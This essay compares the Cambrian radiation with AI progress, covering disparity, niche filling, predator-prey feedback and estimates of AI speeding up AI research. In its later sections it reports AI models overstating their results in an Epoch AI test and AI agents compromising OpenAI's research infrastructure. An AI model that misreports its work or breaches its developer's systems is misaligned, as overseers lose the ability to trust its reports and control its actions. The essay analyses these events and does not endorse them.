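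| Trait | Groups | Constant random change | Pull towards a preferred value | Early burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body size | 38 | 25 | 12 | 1 |
| Body shape | 29 | 14 | 14 | 1 |

The two exceptions, both weakly supported, were monitor lizards, for size, and a family of nearly legless Australian lizards, for shape. Even for Darwin's finches, constant random change fit best. However, the method is much worse at detecting an early burst than at detecting a pull towards a preferred value. When Harmon and colleagues joined their bird groups into a single tree of 236 species, an early burst fit best.

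Hughes, Gerber and Wills (2013), in *Clades reach highest morphological disparity early in their evolution*, seem to have found the opposite in fossils. They tracked disparity through the histories of 98 animal groups and summarized each history by its centre of gravity:

CG = Σ dᵢtᵢ / Σ dᵢ

where dᵢ is the disparity in interval i, and tᵢ is the middle of that interval on a scale from 0 at the group's origin to 1 at its end. If disparity were 4, 3, 2 and 1 in four equal intervals, the centre of gravity would be 0.375. Any value below 0.5 means that disparity was concentrated early.

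Thirty-five of the groups ended at one of the five largest mass extinctions, which cut their histories short, and those groups tended to have late centres of gravity. The average centre of gravity for the other 63 groups was significantly below 0.5, and they were three times as likely to have a significantly early centre as a significantly late one.

The two results may be compatible, because disparity can peak early without leaving a visible early burst in living species. If disparity never fell, the centre of gravity could not be below 0.5. It would be 0.5 if disparity reached its final level at once, and about 0.67 if it rose steadily from zero. So the fossil groups with centres below 0.5 must have lost disparity later. This could have happened because their most unusual members went extinct or, if disparity is an average over pairs, because many near-copies evolved. Harmon and colleagues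 had data only on living species, so they could not see early forms that had died out.

Whether a study finds an early burst also depends on which trait it measures. *Where should we expect to find Early bursts of trait evolution* examined living carnivorans, the order that includes cats, dogs and bears. It found strong support for an early burst in the main combination of ecological traits, but not in body size. Animals of the same size can eat very different foods, so size may be a poor record of how niches filled. Newer studies have also had mixed results. Stroud and colleagues describe one that found an early burst in Australian skinks, no matter how the researchers drew the lines between species, and another that found none in cichlids from the American tropics.

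Open niches may not be the reason disparity peaked early in some groups. If they were, early peaks should be common among groups that radiated just after a mass extinction, as ichthyosaurs did, but Hughes and colleagues found few such groups. They suggest that new traits at the base of a group were probably more important than emptied niches, though their data cannot separate ecological explanations from developmental ones.

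### Filled niches or hardened development

The same ambiguity affects explanations of why so few animal phyla, if any, arose after the early radiations. Erwin (1994), in *Early introduction of major morphological innovations*, counts groups of marine invertebrates with durable skeletons. By the end of the Ordovician, about 443 million years ago, all 11 phyla had appeared, along with 54 of the 56 classes (the rank below phylum) and 152 of the 235 orders (the rank below class). Ranks are a crude measure of novelty because biologists assign them in hindsight. Erwin acknowledges this but thinks new forms would still be concentrated early even if biologists abolished ranks.

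One explanation is that the niches filled. The paleontologist James Valentine compared ecological roles to the squares of a chessboard. A new kind of organism usually moves to a square next to its parent's, but it sometimes makes a long jump, to a very different body and way of life. Long jumps can succeed on an empty board, but most land on occupied squares once the board is crowded. Fewer new forms then survive, though they keep arising at about the same rate.

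The other explanation is that embryonic development became harder to change. An embryo builds its body in steps, and as animals evolved, more of the later steps came to depend on the early ones. Suppose that changing an early step has a 10 percent chance of disrupting each step that depends on it. With 5 dependent steps, the embryo avoids disruption 59 percent of the time, but with 50 it does so only 0.5 percent of the time. New body plans would then be rare however many niches were open.

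The end-Permian extinction, the nearest thing to an experiment, suggests that empty niches alone are not enough to produce new phyla. It killed more than 95 percent of marine invertebrate species, but no new phyla or classes appeared in the Mesozoic era that followed. New families did appear, much as they had in the early Paleozoic.

This favours hardened development, but not decisively. Of 20 broad ecological roles in the sea, 15 were filled in the Triassic, far more than at the start of the Cambrian radiation. In terms of Valentine's model, the extinction had removed most species but left at least one in most kinds of niche. Erwin considers the two explanations compatible, but says filled niches can explain only which new forms succeeded, not how they arose.

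Both explanations are compatible with animals continuing to evolve new shapes. Deline, Greenwood and colleagues, in *Evolution of metazoan morphological disparity*, found that several major phyla, including arthropods and molluscs, kept extending their range of form long after the Cambrian. *Evolution of phenotypic disparity in the plant kingdom* reports that most lineages of vascular plants reached their limits early, while the plant kingdom's overall range of form grew in episodes. Any limit on new forms applied to basic body plans.

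### More kinds or better ones

Erwin points out that personal computers went through a similar narrowing. Most early machines, from companies such as Apple, Tandy and Osborne, needed their own operating systems. IBM's design then took over most of the market, and many manufacturers copied it. The variety of basic designs fell, but the best performance kept rising as chips got faster.

Comparisons between radiations and AI often confuse variety with capability. A radiation increases the number of kinds of organism, whereas an abrupt gain in AI capability raises the best score on some task, which a single model can do. A thousand new chatbots for a thousand trades would resemble a radiation even if none of them could do anything that older models couldn't. One company could also double the longest time horizon of any model while nobody else released anything.

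AI's closest counterpart to an evolutionary radiation is on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models that others can download and modify. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees of its 1.86 million models. Most descendants are fine-tuned models (trained further for some purpose), quantized models (stored with less precise parameters to save memory) or adapters (small sets of extra parameters). IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of its 18 direct descendants had descendants of their own.

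The ten largest model families grew along S-shaped curves, as the logistic equation predicts. A family may stop growing because its niche has filled, but also because developers switch to a newer, better base model. If developers are switching, new families should grow quickly as old ones slow down, whereas filled niches should hold back new families too. Laufer and colleagues leave niches and competition to future work.

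One study treats a model's metadata, such as its licence, languages and task, as its DNA. If each trait had a 15 percent chance of changing at random, a parent and child would share 85 percent of their traits, and two siblings would share a little more than 72 percent (0.85²). But siblings were more alike than parent and child, so children must tend to change in the same direction. Many dropped other languages for English or adopted a more permissive licence.

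These families seem to have gained a great deal of diversity but much less disparity. Some of the likeness between sibling models may be superficial, because fine-tuning tools can write a model's documentation automatically. Metadata also does not measure how well a model performs.

Most users stay close to the base models. Some model families on Hugging Face have nearly 40 generations, but *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7 percent of downloads went to models at least two rounds of modification away from a base model.

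More variety could still raise the best score, since each new design might beat the best so far. But this effect would be weak if designs were independent draws from the same distribution. The nth design would have a 1/n chance of beating all the earlier ones, so the expected number of records after n designs is roughly ln n + 0.58. On average, the first 1,000 models on Hugging Face would set about 7.5 records, and the other 1.86 million would add only about 7.5 more.

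According to Erwin, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman gave a related explanation for the Cambrian pattern, arguing that the major forms appear early because better variants become progressively harder to find. If AI developers searched at random, new records should likewise become rarer. Instead, progress has accelerated on several measures, probably partly because developers build on the best existing methods, which makes AI development more like breeding cows for milk than like a radiation.

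### Full scores and full niches

Benchmark scores often follow S-shaped curves too, so a saturated benchmark can look like a filled niche. Suppose that a model's ability θ rises at a steady rate a, and that its chance of answering a typical question correctly is S = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶿ). Then

dS/dt = aS(1 − S)

This is the logistic equation with a ceiling of 1. But the ceiling exists only because scores can't exceed 100 percent, and ability rises at the same rate throughout. When the best score on a test is 94 percent, it can rise by only 6 more points, however quickly the models improve.

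Each species in a filled niche leaves less food or space for the others, but one model's correct answers on a test don't use up anything another model needs, so ten companies can all score 95 percent. Harder questions would show the differences between their models again. A species shut out of a niche can enter only if the occupants decline or the resources grow.

AI companies compete for limited resources such as customers, investment and chips. If a few coding assistants already had nearly all the paying users, a new one might fail even if it were equally good, and the number of assistants would level off. The best assistant might keep improving quickly because its owner feared losing users, or it might improve more slowly because fewer companies could afford to train a rival. The logistic equation could describe the number of assistants in both cases, but it would not predict how good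 the best one became.

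## Ecological feedback and AI that does AI research

In the logistic equation, the number of niches is fixed, but organisms also create niches for one another. In ecological feedback, some organisms change the conditions of selection for others, which then change the conditions for the first. Biologists who explain the Cambrian radiation this way usually start with predators. In AI development, the feedback loop people most often expect is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones.

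### How predators can multiply ways of life

Suppose nearly all the animals on a seafloor graze on microbes until one lineage starts to eat its neighbours. Selection had favoured animals that fed and reproduced efficiently, and it now also favours those that avoid being eaten. Some lineages evolve shells, while others burrow, swim away or grow too large to swallow. Each defence stops only some attacks, so selection favours predators that can drill, dig or chase. These predators face the same pressure from larger predators.

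A defence can also open up new resources. An animal that burrows to escape predators reaches food buried in the mud, and its burrow lets in water and oxygen that other animals can use.

In *Explaining the Cambrian "Explosion" of Animals* (2006), the paleontologist Charles Marshall gave a reason why predation should increase disparity as well as diversity. He pictured a landscape in which each point is a possible body and its height is how well that body survives and reproduces. A peak, or local optimum, is a body that no small change would improve. Conflicting needs create more peaks, because many compromises work about equally well, but the peaks are lower, because no compromise fully meets every need.

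For example, suppose an animal can have armour, speed, the ability to burrow, or any combination of these. It gathers 10 units of food, minus 2 for each defence it has. A second defence helps little, because armour slows a runner and gets in a burrower's way.

| Number of defences | Food gathered | Chance of surviving predators | Food × survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 8 | 60% | 4.8 |
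| 2 | 6 | 65% | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 70% | 2.8 |

Without predators, the only peak is the animal with no defences, which scores 10. With predators, there are three peaks, one for each single defence, and each scores 4.8. An armoured animal cannot become a fast one by small steps without passing through a worse design, so lineages that reach different peaks tend to stay different.

Marshall's evidence came from the botanist Karl Niklas's simulations of the shapes of early land plants. Niklas found more and lower peaks when the plants had to do several tasks at once, such as catching light, staying upright and spreading spores. This supports the general principle but not the claim that predators made it important in the Cambrian. Marshall also thought animals needed a flexible system of development before they could reach the new peaks, so predation was only part of his explanation.

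### Drilled shells and stirred mud

The clearest early sign of an arms race comes from *Lapworthella*, a small relative of brachiopods that lived in South Australia about 517 million years ago. In *Adaptive responses in Cambrian predator and prey highlight the arms race during the rise of animals*, Bicknell and colleagues (2025) examined more than 200 shells with holes that a predator had probably punched. Over time the shells became thicker and the holes more common, as expected if prey and predators were responding to each other.

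The *Lapworthella* fossils record escalation within one species, which is not a radiation. If every prey species had only grown a thicker shell, neither diversity nor disparity would have risen much. Marshall's argument depends on different lineages evolving different defences, which fossils of a single species cannot show.

Stronger predators do not always produce new body plans. Geerat Vermeij described a later escalation in *The Mesozoic Marine Revolution* (1977). Crabs, fish and snails became better at crushing and drilling shells, and many of their prey evolved stronger shells or burrowed deeper, but no new phyla appeared. Marshall's theory can explain this if earlier lineages had already occupied the main peaks, but the explanation then depends on open niches as well as predators.

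The rocks in Newfoundland that define the start of the Cambrian show how burrowing changed the seafloor. During the Ediacaran, tough microbial mats covered the mud and kept oxygen out of it. For *Early Cambrian origin of the shelf sediment mixed layer* (2018), Gougeon, Mángano and colleagues cut and polished rock samples to measure how much animals had disturbed the layers. In the earliest Cambrian beds, separate burrows a few centimetres deep had usually disturbed no more than 30 percent of the sediment. By about 529 million years ago, animals had stirred some beds so thoroughly that no layers remained, much as they stir the top 5 to 10 centimetres of the seafloor today.

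The change took about 12 million years by the dates that Gougeon and colleagues used, or about 10 million by the current date for the start of the Cambrian. They argue that it brought oxygen and food deeper into the mud, which gave more animals room to live there. The change also wiped out the helicoplacoids, spiral relatives of starfish that lived on firm mud, and forced some other relatives of starfish to attach themselves to harder surfaces. The feedback may have turned negative for a time, because more buried organic matter would have decayed, using up oxygen.

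Predators probably did more to sustain the burst than to start it. They could not appear before there were animals to eat, and active hunters needed more oxygen than grazers did. The same Newfoundland rocks show that animals were already making many more kinds of burrows and trails while the mats were still widespread, so thorough mixing of the sediment came too late to start the radiation. The *Lapworthella* arms race came about 12 million years later still.

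But predation is older than these dates suggest. In 1992 Stefan Bengtson and Yue Zhao reported round holes in the tubes of *Cloudina*, a late Ediacaran animal with one of the earliest mineral skeletons. Drill holes record only attacks on animals that already had hard parts. If skeletons evolved because of soft-bodied hunters, those hunters must have existed before skeletons did and might have left no trace.

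### When feedback runs out

Whether a feedback loop dies away depends on how much each round of change contributes to the next. If the first round brings an improvement of size 1, and every later round brings g times as much as the one before, the total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

when g is less than 1. The total is therefore 2 for a g of 0.5 and 10 for a g of 0.9. From g = 1 upwards it has no finite limit.

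| g | Total after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 | none |
| 1.1 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 57.3 | none |

Early on, a feedback loop that will die away looks much like one that will keep growing. After three rounds, the totals for multipliers of 0.9 and 1.1 differ by less than a quarter, but after twenty rounds the second total is more than six times the first.

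How abrupt the change looks also depends on how long the rounds last. If they all take equally long, a g of 1 produces only steady progress, while a loop with a g of 0.5 and week-long rounds would look like a sudden jump that levels off at twice the first improvement. Rounds may also get shorter. If each took 80 percent as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into five times the length of the first. With a g of 1 or more, the formula would then give unlimited improvement by a fixed date. In practice, something the formula leaves out would run short first.

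For predation, g could be the average number of further kinds of animal that each new kind brings about. It might have been above 1 when few ways of life were occupied and fallen below 1 as more were filled. That would fit a burst of about 20 million years followed by slower change, but the fossil record is too coarse to measure g.

### Rivalry between AI systems

In self-play, an AI system trains against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way in 2017, starting from random moves. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before.

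The game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) resembles predators and prey more closely. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in with ramps. The hiders then locked the ramps out of reach, but the seekers learned to ride on top of a box to the shelter. Finally, the hiders locked every spare box before building. Nobody had programmed any of these strategies, and each one made the next worth learning. No further strategies followed, probably because a simple room with a few boxes and ramps allows few others.

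Computer security has no such fixed amount of room, since people keep writing new software with new flaws. Defence can also disrupt the defender's own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company discovered in July that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a training service and restored it with much tighter restrictions, and the company did much less reinforcement learning while its teams adapted.

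If attackers and defenders in an arms race improve equally, the share of attacks that succeed stays the same, even though either side would easily beat its opponents from a year earlier. Researchers who measure only who wins can therefore miss gains in capability. To measure those gains, they have to test new systems against old opponents.

### A better search for improvements

When AI speeds up AI research, it improves the search for further improvements, whereas AlphaGo Zero became much better at Go but no better at designing learning algorithms. The closest biological parallel to a improving search is evolvability, a lineage's capacity to produce inherited variation that selection can favor. For example, a change in how genes control development might let later mutations alter one limb without damaging the rest of the body.

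Trying more variants does not always speed up improvement by much. Sniegowski, Gerrish and Lenski reported in 1997 that three of the twelve populations in Lenski's *E. coli* experiment had evolved much higher mutation rates, up to about 100 times the ancestor's, within 10,000 generations. In later measurements, populations with high mutation rates adapted only moderately faster than the others. Most of the extra mutations were useless or harmful, and the useful ones competed with each other.

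The comparison with evolvability is weak because natural selection cannot favour a trait for helping a lineage's distant descendants evolve, whereas AI companies deliberately invest in tools for future research. A feedback loop in AI research could therefore strengthen much faster than any similar loop in biology. But if coding agents mainly increase how many things researchers try, the evidence from bacteria gives reason not to expect progress to rise in proportion.

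### What AI agents do in the laboratories

OpenAI estimated in November that agents completed, without human intervention, 46 percent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the rise may come from choosing tasks that suit the agents.

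The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents also failed 75 percent of complex tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

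The Rundown AI, citing Anthropic's figures, reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The index behind these figures weights tasks by human working time, and some of its ratings come from Claude, which is a reason for caution.

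Counts of code are harder to interpret. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this increase that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

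In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI directly tested whether AI models can invent a method. It asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still did not match the method, even though they already knew of it. The test covered only one problem, but the result is good evidence that completing assigned tasks and finding a new method are different abilities.

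### The assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence that AI is speeding up the whole process is METR's assessment of Anthropic. Over 11 weeks ending in October, METR's team studied internal models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times on clearly defined tasks, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on an internal Anthropic version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The earlier acceleration, in 2024, coincided with reasoning models and came before agents could do much research.

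*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4, which suggests that Anthropic may have been partly catching up. The conclusion also depends a good deal on whether internal models are included. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the trend did not change.

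METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thinks that other causes mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for this, and METR acknowledges that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company meets when progress is twice as fast as before and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that the company already has. The benchmark data alone cannot settle this, because the estimate is 1.9 and the interval is so wide.

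The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts five days after METR published. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50 percent chance of it arriving before 2029. They now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, so the forecast adds little independent support to METR's findings.

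### From faster researchers to faster progress

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes more than doubling the output of researchers, because capability grows through more training compute as well as better algorithms. If each contributed half of past growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If algorithms contributed two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

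Finding better algorithms requires experiments as well as labour. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally, so with compute fixed, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour. She allows for a 2- to 3-fold increase in that rate, which would need 4 to 9 times as much labour. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her rough estimate to 10 times as much labour. That would be like giving Anthropic's researchers ten working days for every day that passes.

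Anthropic's staff say informally that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which seems to support her, but their earlier estimates may have been too high. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that in spring 2026 they estimated, on average, that Mythos made them 4 times as productive, while Ryan Greenblatt put the figure at 1.6. Todd expected a 1.6-fold gain to make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. If the staff now overestimate by the same ratio, AI makes them about 5 times as productive.

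The 26 percent figure for August is also hard to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up. If Claude had done that share of the work instantly and had not helped with the rest, the staff would have finished everything 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, they would also have had to do the remaining 74 percent more than seven times as fast. The gap is large, although the share could have changed by October, and agents may also do useful work that nobody would have attempted without them.

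Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers a different explanation. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. In a model that he borrows from Greenblatt, progress in software is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour must increase 7.4-fold to triple the pace if research compute stays fixed, but only threefold if research compute also triples. Tadepalli concludes that AI is responsible for less than half of the acceleration once the extra compute is counted.

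I think he is right to count the compute, but it may belong to the feedback loop. If Anthropic bought more compute for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused that growth. The distinction between compute and software matters mainly for what happens next, because companies can copy software as often as they like but have to wait for chips.

### Compute, experiments and judgement

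The main disagreement about limits is over how well labour can replace compute. In Greenblatt's model, a hundredfold increase in labour raises the pace almost 13-fold even if research compute never grows. In a stricter model, where every idea needs a test of a fixed size, extra labour adds nothing once all the chips are in use. Better researchers can choose better experiments, which favours Greenblatt's model. But tests on small models, which use little compute, miss methods that help only at large scale.

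OpenAI's figures do not distinguish between these possibilities. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but its supply of compute had also grown a great deal. Compute also moves easily between uses. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, Astra's share of the chips fell by 59 percent in a week, but work on other models offset about 85 percent of the decline.

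Judgement could become the bottleneck in research even if compute is plentiful. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' effort. If agents did 90 percent of research work instantly and the other 10 percent stayed as slow as before, research would go only ten times as fast. As of August, high-level planning made up a minimal share of OpenAI's agents' output, and people had stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

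Checking takes human time too, especially if agents overstate their results, as they did in Epoch AI's test. It is a burden even in mathematics, where an argument is much easier to check than a claim that a training method will work on a model a thousand times larger. OpenAI released a large set of AI-written mathematical results on 6 October 2026, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

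METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell which ones it considered or how it ruled them out.

### What would show that g is near 1

Suppose each unit of progress makes AI good enough at research to add another g units. METR's estimates give a rough idea of g. If AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, progress without it would be about 1.18 times the old pace instead of 1.9, so AI multiplies the pace by 1.61. The implied value of g depends on how many rounds of feedback have already taken effect.

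| Share of the acceleration due to AI | AI multiplies the pace by | g if every round has taken effect | g if only one round has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.31 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 80% | 1.61 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 1.90 | 0.47 | 0.90 |

Most of these values are well below 1, so a doubled pace alone is not evidence of a runaway loop. The highest value assumes that AI caused all of the acceleration and that most of its effect is still to come. The value of g may rise as models improve, or fall as researchers use up the easier ideas.

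The next few generations of models will be more informative than any single estimate. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the pace of progress in three successive generations, and the other inputs keep growing at their old rates, then

g = (p₃ − p₂)/(p₂ − p₁)

Suppose that AI alone raised Anthropic's pace from 1 to METR's estimate of 1.9 in a single generation. The next generation's pace would then be about 2.4 if g were 0.5, about 2.7 if g were 0.9, and 2.8 if g were 1. No benchmark can reliably distinguish 2.7 from 2.8. But if each of several generations raised the pace by at least as much as the one before, that would be strong evidence that g was near or above 1. If the pace levelled off at about 2.4 while agents took over more and more of the work, g would be well below 1.

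A company could learn more from an experiment that gave similar research projects the same compute, assigned each at random to a team with the newest model or to one with last year's, and measured how much each team's methods improved a trained model. Repeating this with every model generation would show whether better AI still brought equally large gains in research, without changes in compute confounding the result. Outsiders could repeat Epoch AI's test with many hidden human methods instead of one. If models regularly matched those methods within the same compute budget, the argument that human judgement holds g down would be much weaker.

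## Explanations that combine several causes

Predation helps explain how the Cambrian radiation kept going but not how it began, and most single-cause explanations have a similar gap that another cause might fill. Smith and Harper (2013), in *Causes of the Cambrian Explosion*, counted at least thirty hypotheses from the previous decade, ranging from bursts of star formation in the Milky Way to reorganized genomes. In most of them, one process was the main cause. Smith adds in an interview, Geology Bites' *Paul Smith on the Cambrian Explosion*, that this cause nearly always came from the proposer's own discipline. In one hypothesis the cause was the assembly of a supercontinent, and in another it was the breakup of one.

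### A cascade set off by the sea

Smith and Harper proposed a cascade in which geological, chemical and biological changes reinforced one another. Erosion had worn the continents nearly flat, so a modest rise in sea level could flood them far inland. The water washed weathered rock into the sea, adding calcium and phosphate, a nutrient. Calcium is toxic inside cells, so animals had to get rid of it, and some may have turned the waste into shells. The flooding also enlarged the area of sunlit seafloor below the reach of everyday waves, and larger habitats usually hold more species.

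Living things then added their own feedback loops. Burrowing animals let oxygen into the mud, which allowed other burrowers to live there, and hard parts for attack and defence appeared at about the same time. Smith and Harper name the rise in sea level as a likely trigger, but they do not single out any of these processes as the cause.

That trigger probably came too late. Smith dates the major flooding of North America to about 521 million years ago, at the start of the second of the Cambrian's four main divisions and 18 million years into the period. Mángano and Buatois (2020), in *Cambrian Explosion*, report that the variety of burrows and trails had by then undergone its largest increase in geological history, about 20 million years before the sharp rise in body fossils. Erwin (2015), in *Was the Ediacaran–Cambrian radiation a unique evolutionary event?*, also thinks the pulse of weathered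 rock probably came too late to affect the radiation much. Smith and Harper could reply that the flooding amplified a radiation already under way, but then it would be one more feedback, and the cascade would need a different trigger.

### Four questions instead of one

Smith and Harper gave up the search for a single cause but still wanted a single explanation that connects all the causes. Even if the trigger had come at the right time, one could also object on philosophical grounds that no such explanation need exist, because "the Cambrian explosion" names several facts with different causes. For example, if a forest fire starts on a Tuesday and kills the pines but not the oaks, lightning explains why the fire started that day, and thin bark explains why the pines died.

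It is hard to dispute that a good explanation of one aspect of a radiation may fail to explain another. But the strongest form of the objection, that the separate explanations cannot be combined even in principle, seems overstated because they may share causes. For example, predators could have both sped up the radiation and increased the number of body plans.

At least four features of the radiation need explaining: why it happened when it did, why it was so fast, why it produced so many body plans, and why nothing like it has happened since. The table gives a rough judgement of which mechanisms explain which features.

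| Mechanism | Why then? | Why so fast? | Why so many body plans? | Why not again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More oxygen | Partly | Partly, if many lineages had similar needs | No | Partly, if oxygen stayed high enough afterwards |
| Rising seas and nutrients | Only for the later phase | Partly | No | No, because seas rose again |
| Developmental toolkit | No, it arose too early | No | Partly | Partly, if development became harder to change |
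| Open niches | No, they had long been open | Partly | Partly | Partly, once animals had filled the basic roles |
| Ecological feedback | No, something had to start it | Yes | Partly | No, because arms races recurred |

In *The Latest Ediacaran Wormworld Fauna*, Schiffbauer and colleagues (2016) similarly think that environmental changes fit the timing but not the evolutionary pattern, which ecological explanations fit better. Mángano and Buatois likewise find no well-supported mechanism by which oxygen or any other proposed environmental trigger could create new body plans.

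People who seem to disagree about the cause may therefore be answering different questions. A geochemist who credits oxygen and a geneticist who credits the genetic toolkit could both be right if the geochemist is explaining when the radiation happened and the geneticist is explaining the variety it produced.

### The last condition gets the credit

Some events happen only when several causes are all present. Smith describes the genetic system for building bilaterian bodies as a prerequisite that sat in animal populations until the environment was suitable. "You can't have either/or; you've got to have both," he says. Schiffbauer and colleagues compare the radiation to a series of switches, each necessary for the later ones but not enough to guarantee them.

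An event that needs several conditions happens when the last one is met. Suppose an AI ability needs enough hardware, enough data and a suitable training method. Hardware becomes sufficient in year 3 and data in year 5, and a suitable method becomes available in year 9. The ability appears suddenly in year 9, and most people credit the method.

The method explains when the ability appeared. If someone had found the method two years earlier, the ability would have appeared in year 7, whereas getting the hardware two years earlier would have changed nothing. But the method would have been useless without the hardware, so it only partly explains the ability itself.

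The jump is larger when more unused inputs have accumulated. Suppose hardware and data both double every year, and the method for using them arrives in year 9. By then, developers have 64 times the hardware and 16 times the data that the smallest working system needs. If the scarcer input sets the limit, they can immediately build a system 16 times the minimum size. If the method had arrived in year 6, the first system could have been at most twice the minimum size, and developers would have reached 16 times gradually over the next three years. AI forecasters often call such an unused surplus an overhang.

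Causes can also substitute for one another, so that more of one makes up for less of another. This makes the rise smoother. The table compares the two cases, assuming for simplicity that substitutes contribute equally.

| Year | What arrives | Share of the gain if all three are needed | Share of the gain if each adds a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Hardware | 0% | 33% |
| 5 | Data | 0% | 67% |
| 9 | Method | 100% | 100% |

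Long quiet periods are less surprising when several conditions are all required. Suppose three conditions arrive independently, each at a constant rate and after an average wait of 10 million years. On average, the first arrives after 3.3 million years, the second after 8.3 million and the last after 18.3 million, so more than half of the total wait comes after two conditions are already in place. In a cascade, one change helps to bring about the next, so the waits would not be independent and the last gap could be much shorter.

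One proposed cause is the evolution of a gut that let animals eat large pieces of food. Smith and Harper cite an estimate that this gut arose about 650 million years ago, more than 100 million years before the main radiation, and they treat the gap as evidence against that cause. The gap is a good reason to think the gut did not determine the timing, but the radiation could still have required it.

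Ecologists study a chemical version of joint necessity, in which an animal's growth depends on whichever element is scarcest relative to its needs. If an animal needs one atom of phosphorus for every 100 of carbon, but its food contains one for every 200, extra carbon will not speed its growth. Extra phosphorus will, until the ratio reaches 1 to 100 and carbon becomes the limit. Tumolo, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear thinking in ecology and evolution*, call the ratio at which the limit switches the threshold elemental ratio. They suggest that increases in oxygen, calcium and phosphate together may have released Cambrian animals from such limits.

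This adds a reason for bursts to end, since another limit takes effect once the first is removed. Too much of an input that was scarce can also be harmful. Tumolo and colleagues describe an experiment in which water fleas grew fastest on food with an intermediate ratio of carbon to phosphorus, and more slowly when the food had more or less phosphorus.

### The Ordovician radiation

The Ordovician period, from about 487 to 443 million years ago, is a useful comparison because its radiation occurred under several of the same conditions. Shallow seas covered even more of the continents, plankton became more abundant, and large new predators such as nautiloids spread. Oxygen probably rose too. The number of marine families roughly tripled, and the numbers of genera and species also increased greatly.

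But very few new body plans appeared. Bryozoans, tiny filter-feeders that live in colonies, are the only phylum that paleontologists have usually dated to the Ordovician, and some think they have found Cambrian bryozoans.

So rising seas, more food and new predators could greatly increase diversity without producing many new phyla. The Cambrian must have had something else, and Erwin's account of development suggests it might have been the formation of tightly linked groups of genes, which he calls kernels. One kernel in sea urchin embryos has five or six genes that control the early layout of one region of the body. These genes regulate one another so closely that disturbing any of them disables the whole group. Kernels have changed little in 500 million years. Most seem to have formed in the Ediacaran and perhaps the Cambrian, and evolution has since mainly changed the genes that act before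 or after them.

Erwin thinks ecosystems evolved in a similar way, with animals building the basic network of grazers, burrowers and predators once and later evolution mostly rearranging or adding to it. We cannot tell from the Ordovician whether ecology or development mattered more, because by then the basic ecological roles were filled and the kernels were in place. The end-Permian extinction is ambiguous for a similar reason.

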